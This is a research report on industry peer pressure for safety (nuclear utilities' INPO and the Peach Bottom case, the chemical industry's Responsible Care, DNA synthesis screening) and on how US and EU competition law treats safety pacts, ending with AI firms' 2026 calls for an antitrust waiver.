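Peers can also press a firm to do more on safety. US nuclear utilities, chemical makers and DNA suppliers have each set minimum standards and tried to hold their weakest firms to them, but their methods differ greatly. The utilities pay an institute to inspect every plant and share the grades with all their chief executives. The chemical makers adopted a code and for years assessed their own compliance. The DNA suppliers agreed to screen customers' orders for dangerous sequences, and each company does its own screening.

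The nuclear design seems to have worked best, but it also had the most help from government.

### Why nuclear utilities inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident hurt the whole industry, not only the company responsible. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), cite research showing that electric utilities' shares lost value afterward. They also quote the founding chairman of the body the utilities then set up, who said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

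That body is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to a transcript from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, INPO's founders later told the agency that many people in the industry had seen by April and May 1979 that utilities needed a way to help each other focus on safety. A presidential commission on the accident then urged the industry to set and police its own standards, and the institute opened that December.

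The utilities also had a direct financial reason to watch each other. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, points out that plant owners in effect insure one another under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability. If a careless operator had an accident, even careful operators in all the other states could have to help pay for it.

The institute belongs to the companies it inspects. Members elect its board every year, and the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* records a board of 12 chief executives and 2 presidents of member utilities. The utilities had a strong reason to want honest grades, because a flattering report on a dangerous plant would put all of them at risk. Without that reason, their control of the board could easily have led to lenient grades.

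### How the institute grades a plant

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the institute as a possible model for oil companies after the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and the institute inspected each site every two years.

For each inspection, a team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant, and then a week or two writing up and reviewing the results. About a third of the team were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that inspection only. Someone who runs a control room knows where a tired crew will cut corners, and takes any good ideas from the inspected plant back to their own.

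The team watched people work, including operators handling simulated emergencies, and avoided checklists. The plant then had to respond with a plan for each problem the team found. If the plant was doing badly, the institute came back to check whether the plan was working and arranged help from other plants.

Each site also received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, 40% to 50% got a 2, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4, which would be between 7 and 10 sites. The public never saw the grades. Once a year, the institute's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. A chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

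The Deepwater Horizon commission was told that the meeting was not meant to shame anyone, but shame seems hard to avoid in that setting. The other people in the room ran similar plants and could tell a good explanation from a poor one. They also had money at stake in the answer. The institute put the question to everyone at the same meeting, which avoided the difficulty in the earlier worked example, where someone had to volunteer to punish the laggard.

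Insurance added to the pressure from the grades. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly, required the institute's report on each of Philadelphia Electric's reactors as a condition of cover. Devanney believes that a plant outside the institute would find insurance nearly impossible to get. Membership is legally voluntary, but a utility that resigned might be unable to operate.

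The institute also met the NRC four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants. It now collects data steadily between inspections, including how components perform and how many incidents a plant has had, its representative Jeff Place said in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

### Peach Bottom

The institute's methods are normally confidential, but one case left a detailed record. On 11 January 1988 the institute's president, Zack Pate, wrote a 12-page letter to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board about Peach Bottom, the company's two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania. The utility's president forwarded the letter to the NRC less than three weeks later (Austin, 1988).

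By Pate's account, the institute had been warning the company for three years. In December 1984 its inspectors reported declining performance and "a pervasive unwillingness by managers and supervisors" to correct poor work. The institute brought the next inspection forward to December 1985 and gave the plant a 5. The company's managers reacted so defensively to the results that Pate wrote a special letter to the chief executive, James Everett. In April 1986 he met Everett privately about an incident in which operators had mishandled the control rods.

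The regulator, the NRC, also put pressure on the company. It fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 for a series of operator errors, and the NRC's chairman met Everett privately that November. The institute found some improvement in another early inspection and raised the grade to 4.

A tip-off led to the plant's closure. Late in 1986 the company had put six engineers from General Electric on the shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them and at least once barred one from the control area. The engineers complained to the company's managers without result, then went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the company to shut both reactors because operators had been sleeping on duty.

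The Peach Bottom nuclear plant ran for more than a year after its first grade of 5 and stopped only when the regulator ordered it to, although the Deepwater Horizon commission wrote that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown.

The institute had more influence once the plant was closed. In April 1987 Everett asked it to form a panel of five industry people to advise on the recovery. The panel told him repeatedly that head office shared the blame, but the company kept treating the trouble as a local problem. In August Pate bypassed Everett and told a committee of the board that the recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that any improvements would probably not last.

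The company then took its case to the regulator in September. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reports that a spokesman called the reaction of the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard Zech give. The institute inspected the plant again that month and gave it another 5. When the institute presented its findings in October, Everett asked, in effect, why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

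In December Pate asked to see the company's own investigation of the sleeping. The chief operating officer resisted until Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. An institute manager found about seven inches of interview notes with no summary or conclusions. Witnesses described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. Others mentioned video games and fights with rubber bands and paper balls. These were allegations, but Pate thought they showed a worse situation than the company had admitted to the institute.

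In his January letter, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" but put most of the blame on head office. The company had removed shift workers and the plant manager from their jobs, while nobody at headquarters seemed to have faced any consequences. Pate warned that operators across the country would conclude that management had made them scapegoats. He wrote that hiring one senior outsider would not be enough, and he asked the company to send the letter to its insurer, to the utilities that owned shares in the plant and to the NRC's chairman.

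Each of those readers could hurt Philadelphia Electric in ways the institute could not. The insurer could reconsider its coverage, the co-owners could demand compensation for the closed plant, and the NRC could keep it shut.

When Austin forwarded the letter, he told the NRC that it raised no new substantive issues, but he accepted full responsibility on behalf of the company's senior managers. By then the company had hired 29 outsiders and was looking for a new head of nuclear operations. Everett promised his personal support for the changes in the Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988). He and Austin left the company that year.

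It is hard to tell how much the letter contributed to their departure, because the plant had already been idle for most of a year and the regulator had publicly humiliated them. But it gave the directors an expert opinion, from people with no obvious reason to exaggerate, that the two most senior executives were to blame. The NRC also considered the institute's concerns when it reviewed the restart plan.

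The two bodies sometimes wanted different things. Pate complained that the company was adding too many independent checks on its operators, partly to please the NRC, and that these undermined the managers who were supposed to be in charge. In *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, Stello (1988) of the NRC's staff proposed penalties for the members of the shift crews as well as for the utility.

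### How much credit peer pressure deserves

The best-known case for the institute is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees. The book describes appalling safety before Three Mile Island and surprisingly successful self-regulation after it. Drawing on well over 100 interviews, Rees argues that the institute gave the industry a shared sense of what a responsible operator does.

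One objection is that outsiders cannot check the grades. People living near Peach Bottom in 1986 had no way to learn that it had the lowest grade available, and researchers cannot easily test whether a plant with a 4 is more dangerous than one with a 2. Secrecy does make managers more candid with inspectors, because their answers will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Other chief executives, who are best able to use the grades, can still see them. But the system depends on those executives wanting honest grades, and the public has to trust that they do.

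The regulator's role is a bigger problem for Rees's argument. Peach Bottom suggests that peers could diagnose the trouble well before the NRC closed the plant, but could not make a stubborn management fix it. Three years of inspections, letters and private meetings achieved less than the NRC's shutdown order. Rees later called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox quote the phrase in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), where they compare the institute with the chemical industry's programme. They report that the institute had revealed its assessment of a plant to the NRC only twice, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

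Two disclosures in 20 years could mean that the institute was reluctant to use its strongest sanction, or that the threat usually worked. The public record can't settle this, because it contains no angry letters about utilities that quietly improved after a poor grade. Peach Bottom is famous partly because the normal process failed there.

The general improvement in nuclear safety does not show how much peer pressure helped either, because the utilities, the NRC and INPO were all working on the same plants at the same time. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), the industry's own report on the previous 20 years, credits the utilities, a strong NRC and INPO together. Most likely, INPO found problems earlier than the NRC would have, and the NRC's power gave utilities a reason to listen to INPO.

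### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's equivalent of Three Mile Island came in December 1984, when gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical makers started a programme called Responsible Care the next year. In October 1989 the US association, by then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the programme and made it a condition of membership. The same association, now the American Chemistry Council, had handled the vinyl chloride data in the 1970s.

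American chemical companies were worried about their reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. People who did not live near a plant barely distinguished one chemical company from another, so a clean company could not repair its reputation alone.

Members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, accidents, transport and relations with neighbours. The codes specified what a company had to organise but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes" but gave no amount. As King and Lenox point out, a company could comply either by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

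Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's stated policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the programme, but by 2000 it had not expelled anyone for this.

King and Lenox tested whether peer pressure without formal penalties was enough to make members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, reduce their emissions. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories report their emissions, to study 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were large companies, so they owned about a third of the facilities.

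Because some chemicals are far more poisonous than others, the researchers weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with what they would expect from a plant of its size making similar products.

Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and then improved more slowly. The slower improvement is less certain, because the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each company only with itself over time. This was partly because few companies joined or left. The researchers found no sign in any version of the analysis that membership made a company improve faster.

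The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions did fall by nearly half. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members improved at about the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox said that public pressure and more efficient production were the main reasons for the industry's progress.

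### Later estimates for pollution and accidents

King and Lenox faced a problem common to most studies of voluntary programmes. Companies choose whether to join, so members may differ from non-members in ways the programme did not cause. A company might join because it expects trouble cutting its pollution and wants help. It would then improve slowly even if the help was useful.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to address this problem by looking at a company's other plants. If regulators in New Jersey force Dow to clean up a plant there, joining the programme costs Dow less because it has already done some of the work. Membership covers all of Dow's plants, including one in Louisiana, where the New Jersey rules do not directly reduce pollution. If the Louisiana plant's emissions change when Dow joins for this reason, the programme is a more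 plausible cause.

They also thought King and Lenox relied on poor data about output. A plant whose production fell by 20% was supposed to report a ratio of 0.8, but might enter 8 or 80 instead.

An early draft of the study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. It found no reduction in pollution relative to output, and in some versions of the analysis an increase of 7% to 9%. The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies and found a larger effect, with membership raising a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel roughly four years of progress.

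The estimate changed too much between drafts to be precise. Its direction is more convincing, because two teams using different methods found no benefit.

The results for accidents were different. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also examined 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership in the programme prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69% reduction. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would be a reduction of roughly 15% from the same starting point. Both estimates are favourable to the programme, but they differ widely.

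One plausible reason members might prevent accidents but not pollution is that an accident at one company also hurts the others. Barnett and King studied the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations after 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident at one company reduced the value of others in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1%. An explosion makes the news and frightens investors in every chemical company. A slow release of solvent into the air attracts much less attention, so companies had less reason to press each other about it.

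After the programme began, one company's accident caused negligible losses to others, perhaps simply because the programme's existence reassured investors or because memories of Bhopal had faded. This was a success for the association, but it may also have weakened the programme, because companies that lose nothing from another's accident have less reason to put time and goodwill into making that company safer.

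### Why a code without expulsions attracts weak firms

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists adverse selection, in which an offer appeals most to the people or firms the organiser least wants, among the main threats to programmes like this. For example, a health insurer that charges everyone the same price will attract people who expect to be ill.

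Suppose that membership of a safety programme is worth 2 to a clean chemical company and 4 to a dirty one, which has more to fear from inspectors and lawsuits. Meeting the code costs the clean company 1, because it already does most of what the code requires, and costs the dirty one 6. If the association checks and expels, the clean company joins and gains 1. The dirty company would lose 2 by joining and complying, so it stays out. If nobody checks, the dirty company can join, change nothing and gain 4. (These numbers are invented.)

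Customers and regulators will eventually notice that members are no cleaner than other companies, and membership will then be worth less. Once membership is worth less than 1 to the clean company, that company has no reason to stay.

The American evidence supports only part of this explanation. Members did pollute more than average, but King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies to join after 1990 and no sign that clean ones left. Many participants had belonged to the association long before it had a code, and they came under the code because they were already members. The larger failure was probably moral hazard, since companies that already had the benefits of membership had little reason to follow the code.

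An industry association has reasons to avoid expelling a company that falls short on safety. It would lose the company's dues and whatever influence it had over the company. The public would learn that one of the association's members was dangerous, which is the kind of news its safety programme was meant to prevent. Competition law also limits how rivals can punish one another.

The Deepwater Horizon commission cites an account of executives from leading companies informally pressing laggards at industry meetings, and thought this mattered more than the formal power to expel them. That may be true of accidents. On pollution, the figures suggest that the executives either did not press hard or did not know which companies to press, because each had written its own report.

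### Outside certification after 2005

The association responded to its critics. In 2002 its representative Terry Yosie told the Duke Chronicle that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system. From 2005 every member needed an outside auditor to certify its system.

*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covers 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and reports no significant change in the probability or severity of accidents at members' plants compared with other plants. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* covers 821 plants over the same years and reports no statistically discernible effect on average emissions. Third-party certification ought to have helped if self-assessment was the main weakness.

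Certification may have had a small benefit that the studies missed, because serious accidents are rare and emissions fluctuate from year to year. But if outside audits had greatly improved the programme, at least one of the two studies should have detected it.

The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. A management-system certificate shows that a company has procedures and follows them, but not that its plants are cleaner than its competitors'. The nuclear institute's inspectors also looked at procedures, but they gave a grade that every other chief executive heard. A chemical company that barely passed its audit received much the same certificate as one that did very well.

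More than 150 companies still take part in the programme, about the same number as in 1996, according to 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program* (2024), which quotes a DuPont executive who says members now report their performance against specific measures.

### Screening orders for DNA

DNA-synthesis companies make genes to order and post them to laboratories. Most customers want them for ordinary research, but someone could order parts of a dangerous virus. Suppliers can reduce this risk by checking who the customer is and comparing the order with known sequences of dangerous organisms.

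The comparison raises many false alarms because dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives. Someone trained in biology has to decide whether a suspicious match matters. That takes time and money, so a supplier that skips it can charge less and deliver faster.

In 2009 DNA-synthesis firms argued over whether a human expert should have to review suspicious matches when they screened orders. The International Association Synthetic Biology, a mainly German trade group, had drafted a code that required this. Two bigger suppliers, GeneArt of Germany and DNA2.0 of California, proposed a cheaper method in which software would compare orders with a fixed list of dangerous sequences.

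The cheaper proposal could have dragged down the stricter one. Suppose that one order in 20 raises an alarm and that an expert's review costs $60. The average cost is only $3 an order, but a supplier with thin margins might not want to pay it when its biggest competitors do not. (These figures are also invented.)

The stricter side won on the main point, human review. The association adopted its code, which required it, in November 2009. The same month, GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined three other suppliers to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol also required human review. Peer pressure was probably not the only reason, because the US government was about to publish its own draft guidance on screening.

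Both codes bound only the companies that signed them, which was their weakness. An association can embarrass or expel a member that stops screening, but it can't expel a supplier that never joined. That supplier's customers may not object to the lack of screening either, since most are legitimate buyers who want a low price.

Governments can put pressure on those suppliers through their customers. In 2024 the White House issued a policy that would require federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. Suppliers would have had to screen orders to sell to much of the American market, whether or not they belonged to the consortium. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

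### When a floor holds

The three industries differ in almost everything that might make peer pressure work:

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | DNA synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | The institute's staff and employees of other utilities | The company itself, with outside auditors from 2005 | Mainly the company itself |
| What a failure costs | A bad grade in front of other chief executives, and possible trouble with the insurer | Very little, with no expulsions by 2000 | Standing with peers and careful customers |
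| Whether one firm's accident harms all | Yes, through public opinion and shared liability | Yes after Bhopal, but much less after 1989 | Probably, though no disaster has tested it |
| What the state threatens | Closing the plant | Pollution and safety laws that apply to non-members too | Little so far, beyond voluntary guidance and the disputed funding rule |

The nuclear industry had every condition in its favour, so it is hard to tell from its case which ones mattered. The chemical industry is more useful because some of its conditions changed while others stayed the same. Outside auditors began inspecting chemical firms in 2005 and the results barely changed, so inspection seems not to be enough unless someone also faces consequences for a bad result.

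Companies in the programme appear to have reduced accidents, which hurt their peers, but not emissions, which mostly did not, although the penalties were equally weak for both. This suggests that companies press one another only when they share the harm. However, this is only one comparison, and the accident estimates vary a great deal.

Shared harm gives firms a motive to press each other on safety, but Peach Bottom shows that motive and good information can still fail when management refuses to listen. King and Lenox concluded that a programme may need penalties from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or an independent certifier. Outsiders are also less likely than member firms to use a penalty to get rid of a competitor. The nuclear institute had such an outsider in the NRC. Regulation also limited competition between utilities, so they had little reason to sabotage each other and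 the institute could be frank.

The size of the group also matters. Twenty-six chief executives can meet in one room and remember who had a 4 last year. King and Lenox's sample included about 1,500 chemical companies, and even the 160 in the programme were too many for that kind of scrutiny. The nuclear industry may soon learn how well its method works with a larger group, because new companies are planning to build reactors. Place says the institute wants to help them from the design stage onwards.

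## Where competition law draws the line

The Sherman Act forbids competitors from agreeing to impose some sanctions that each could lawfully impose alone. The ban applies whether the target lags or leads on safety, because the act has no exemption for agreements that make products safer.

US courts treat the worst kinds of agreement among competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, meaning they won't hear arguments that the agreement did some good. They judge most others under the rule of reason, deciding whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps. A victim that wins a private suit normally collects three times its losses.

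For the sanctions in this report, the rules work out roughly like this:

| Sanction | Usually lawful if | Risky or unlawful if |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | It is accurate | It is false advertising, or part of an agreed boycott |
| Expulsion | The firm can compete without the association | The association controls something the firm needs |
| Refusal to deal | Each firm decides alone | Competitors agree on it |
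| Votes on a standard | Members argue on the merits | Competitors rig the process |
| Lawsuits | The claim has a reasonable basis | The claim is baseless and meant to burden a rival |
| Lobbying | The firms really want the government to act | The lobbying is a sham |

### Boycotts and expulsions

In the 1930s, American dress designers could do little about shops that sold cheap copies of their work. The 176 garment makers in the Fashion Originators' Guild agreed not to supply any shop that stocked copies. The guild's investigators searched stores, its private tribunals decided which dresses were copies, and it fined members that sold to a blacklisted shop. About 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate.

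In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), the Guild wanted to show that copying was a real wrong and that its boycott was a reasonable response. The Supreme Court ruled against the Guild, holding that even if every state had outlawed copying, manufacturers could not band together to enforce the ban themselves.

If the dresses had been dangerous products, the Guild would have been enforcing a minimum safety standard, with inspections and penalties that many safety programmes lack. The ruling suggests that companies cannot enforce such a standard by jointly refusing to supply shops that sell a non-compliant firm's products.

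In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the American Gas Association had denied its safety seal to a company's gas burner. The company alleged that utilities in the association then refused to supply gas to anyone who used the burner, and the Court similarly held that such a refusal would be illegal. An association can therefore test products and publish the results, but its members take a much bigger legal risk if they agree to stop customers from using a product that fails.

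Expelling a member is legally safer. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled Pacific. Pacific said it was expelled because it also sold wholesale, while the cooperative said Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership. The Supreme Court held that the expulsion, even without a hearing, was not illegal per se unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that shops needed to compete.

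On that reasoning, the more a firm needs its membership in an industry group, the greater the legal risk of expelling it generally is. The chemical makers' association could probably have expelled members that ignored Responsible Care, since a company can make chemicals without belonging to the association. Expelling a utility from the nuclear industry's institute would be harder to defend because the utility might then be unable to get insurance, although a court might well accept that insurers have good reason to want an inspection.

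### Safety as a reason not to compete

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price. A client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to skimp on their work, and that badly designed structures endanger the public.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. Congress had already chosen competition, so the society could not defend its rule by arguing that competition was harmful. The Court pointed out that cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also cause serious harm if badly made, so an exception for dangerous products would leave little of the law in force.

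This ruling is a serious obstacle for safety pacts, because the usual argument for them is that competition makes companies cut corners on safety. It doesn't forbid every pact, and companies can still argue that a standard helps competition, for example by letting customers trust a product they cannot test themselves.

Suppose every saw maker agrees to fit a guard. Customers can no longer buy a cheaper saw without one, so the makers would have to show that the standard was reasonable, but they could still compete on price and on better guards. If they instead agree that nobody will sell a better guard until all of them are ready, they stop competing on the guard itself. The carmakers made this second kind of agreement when they set joint launch dates for smog controls.

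### Control of standards

Companies often write safety standards together, and US courts accept this because engineers from the industry usually know the most about the product. Courts are less tolerant when a company uses the process to get rid of a rival.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code, which most US states had adopted as law, required a device that cuts off the fuel when a boiler runs low on water. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices, but in 1971 a small company called Hydrolevel took an important customer from it with a version that included a time delay.

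A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the chairman helped draft a letter asking the society about time delays. The society passed the letter to the same chairman, who wrote a reply suggesting that devices with time delays were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the reply against Hydrolevel, which eventually went out of business.

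In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable for its volunteers' scheme against a competitor's product, although the society had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. The Court reasoned that liability would encourage the society to police its volunteers. A body that sets safety standards therefore has a strong reason not to let a company's employees judge a competitor's product.

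*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from Indian Head's attempt to have the National Electrical Code permit plastic pipes for electrical wires, which traditionally ran through steel ones. An expert panel approved the change. Steel companies then recruited 230 people to join the association that published the code, and spent more than $100,000 to register them and bring them to its annual meeting. Members at the meeting rejected plastic by 394 votes to 390.

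The steel companies had followed the association's rules, but the Court still upheld a verdict against Allied, the largest maker of steel pipe for wiring. It said companies could use accurate scientific evidence to argue against a product, but could not pack a private standards body with people who had an economic interest in the result. SawStop's complaint about its rivals' votes failed partly because the judges saw only ordinary participation in standard-setting.

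These rulings protect a firm that leads on safety better than a rule about the content of standards would, because a judge can't easily decide whether a time delay makes a boiler dangerous but can tell who wrote the answer. The rulings give less help against members who follow a fair process and sincerely vote for a weak standard.

### Pressure through politics

Companies have much more freedom when they pressure a rival through the government. In the 1950s a group of railroads hired a publicity firm to turn the public against long-distance trucking, partly through groups that only looked independent. The campaign helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks.

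In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid companies to seek government action together, even if they intend to hurt competitors and deceive the public. The Court reasoned that officials need to hear what people want and that the Constitution protects the right to petition. The exception is a sham, in which a company uses the procedure itself to harm a competitor, for example by filing baseless objections to make a rival pay for lawyers.

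Competition law leaves a large gap because it restricts boycotts but protects joint appeals to government. If the big beef packers had agreed not to supply any shop that sold Creekstone's tested beef, they would have risked a boycott suit and triple damages. But they could lawfully ask the Department of Agriculture to stop the tests, which would hurt Creekstone at least as much. The same protection covers joint lobbying against a bill supported by a firm that leads on safety.

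The gap can also help companies that want a minimum safety standard. They can jointly ask a legislature to make their standard compulsory. If it does, the government can enforce the standard against firms that never joined, such as a DNA supplier that does not screen its orders.

The Constitution also protects some boycotts. In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, stopped shopping at white-owned businesses to press for desegregation and fairer hiring. A state court ordered the organisers and participants to pay the merchants about $1.25 million. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that the First Amendment protects a peaceful boycott for political change, and that merchants could recover only losses caused by violence or threats.

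Gun owners who stopped buying from Smith & Wesson over its settlement with the government had much the same protection, but the callers who threatened to kill its chief executive did not. Competitors generally cannot rely on *Claiborne* to protect their own commercial boycotts. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington, D.C. had jointly refused new court-appointed cases until the city raised their pay. They argued that their boycott was political expression, but the Supreme Court held that it was illegal price-fixing because they stood to gain financially.

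The line is harder to draw when a trade association publicly attacks a leader and customers then leave it. Each customer decides alone, and criticism is generally lawful if it is true. A leader that lost half its sales this way might have no antitrust claim unless it could show that its rivals had agreed to do more than criticise it.

### How EU law separates a floor from a ceiling

EU law also restricts agreements among competitors, but the European Commission's advice on safety and environmental agreements is more explicit about leaving firms free to do better.

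Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel* explains that when the Commission fined the German carmakers in the diesel case, it reduced the fines by 20% because its legal theory was new. In a guidance letter sent the same day, the European Commission (2021) listed joint work by the carmakers that it saw no reason to investigate further. The letter gave the views of the Commission's competition staff and was not a formal decision.

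The carmakers had standardised the AdBlue tank's filler opening so that every bottle and pump would fit. They had jointly developed software for dosing AdBlue, but each company supplied its own data for each model. They had also written minimum quality requirements for parts, and each company could exceed them. None of this appeared to limit how well the system cleaned the exhaust.

Under the letter, the companies could also take a common position on future emission laws, provided they used it only to influence legislation and not to coordinate what they sold. This resembles the American rule on lobbying. The smog case suggests this limit may be hard to enforce, since a joint message to regulators also discouraged changes to the cars.

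In 2023 the Commission published guidelines that include a chapter on sustainability agreements. A common standard is unlikely to raise concerns if it meets six conditions:

- Every interested competitor can take part in a transparent process.
- Companies that do not want to take part have no obligation to comply.
- Participants can go further than the standard requires.
- They share no commercially sensitive information beyond what the standard needs.
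- Outsiders have fair access to the results.
- The standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants have no more than 20% of any affected market.

The third condition rules out agreeing on a maximum standard. The second also limits agreements on a minimum standard, because participants can promise to meet it but cannot impose it on a lagging firm that stays out.

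An agreement that fails these conditions can still be lawful if its benefits outweigh the harm, each restriction is necessary, consumers receive a fair share of the benefits, and competition remains. Under the guidelines, benefits to society at large can count only if the people who benefit overlap substantially with the customers who pay. For example, drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air. A safeguard that mainly protects people who never buy the product would be harder to justify.

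### Whether AI companies need a waiver

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He also wrote that the US government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

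Whether he is right depends on what the companies would agree to. They can share technical information about attacks and vulnerabilities without a waiver. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break the law. A company also needs no waiver to slow down alone or to let outside evaluators inspect its work.

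Common safety tests are probably lawful too, if the process is open and each company can do more than the tests require. The legal risk would grow if the big developers agreed to deny computing power or customers to anyone who failed the tests, since that would look much like the Guild's boycott.

But Amodei's plan also includes limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. A private agreement on such limits would restrict what the companies could offer their customers. Their main defence would be that competition had become dangerous, the same argument that failed for the engineers. Amodei was therefore right that part of his proposal needs legal protection, though the word "conversations" understates what that part involves.

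OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on 13 September that his company did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work", The Indian Express reported. He was referring to independent evaluators and the hope that other companies would learn from OpenAI's methods and propose their own. The law allows this as long as companies don't use the shared standards to agree on release dates. His reply does not show that they could agree on a common speed limit without an exemption, so he and Amodei may disagree less than it seems.

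*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The charge has some force if the companies only want to talk about safety. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says competition law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security, so an exemption for it would add little except cover for something else. The charge is weaker if the companies want to slow down jointly, because competition law is a real obstacle to that.

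A company's lawyers may also advise it to avoid a discussion that is probably lawful, because the company could have to pay three times the damage it caused if they misjudge the law, and nobody has yet tested these rules on AI development. This is a stronger reason for clearer guidance than for an exemption.

The critics' stronger argument is about who would use the exemption. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that audits are a fixed cost that large companies absorb easily but start-ups do not. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the proposal "a cartel by any other name". The companies could meet part of this objection by letting smaller developers help write the standards, as the EU guidelines would require, but that would not make a joint slowdown lawful.

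### Who could grant a waiver

A federal agency cannot protect the companies completely. The Justice Department can review a plan and say that it does not intend to sue, but customers and state attorneys general still can. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers only partial protection. For joint research that companies have reported to the government, the act requires courts to use the rule of reason and limits private plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of the usual triple damages.

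Full protection would need an act of Congress. The Defense Production Act already allows something similar. During the pandemic in 2020, that law gave medical suppliers a defence against antitrust suits when they coordinated scarce equipment, but only under a plan that federal officials had approved and supervised. A waiver for AI would be easier to justify if it had similar supervision, a fixed list of subjects and an end date.

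Political encouragement does not protect companies from antitrust suits. At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Federal officials had also encouraged the carmakers' joint smog research, but the Justice Department still sued the carmakers.

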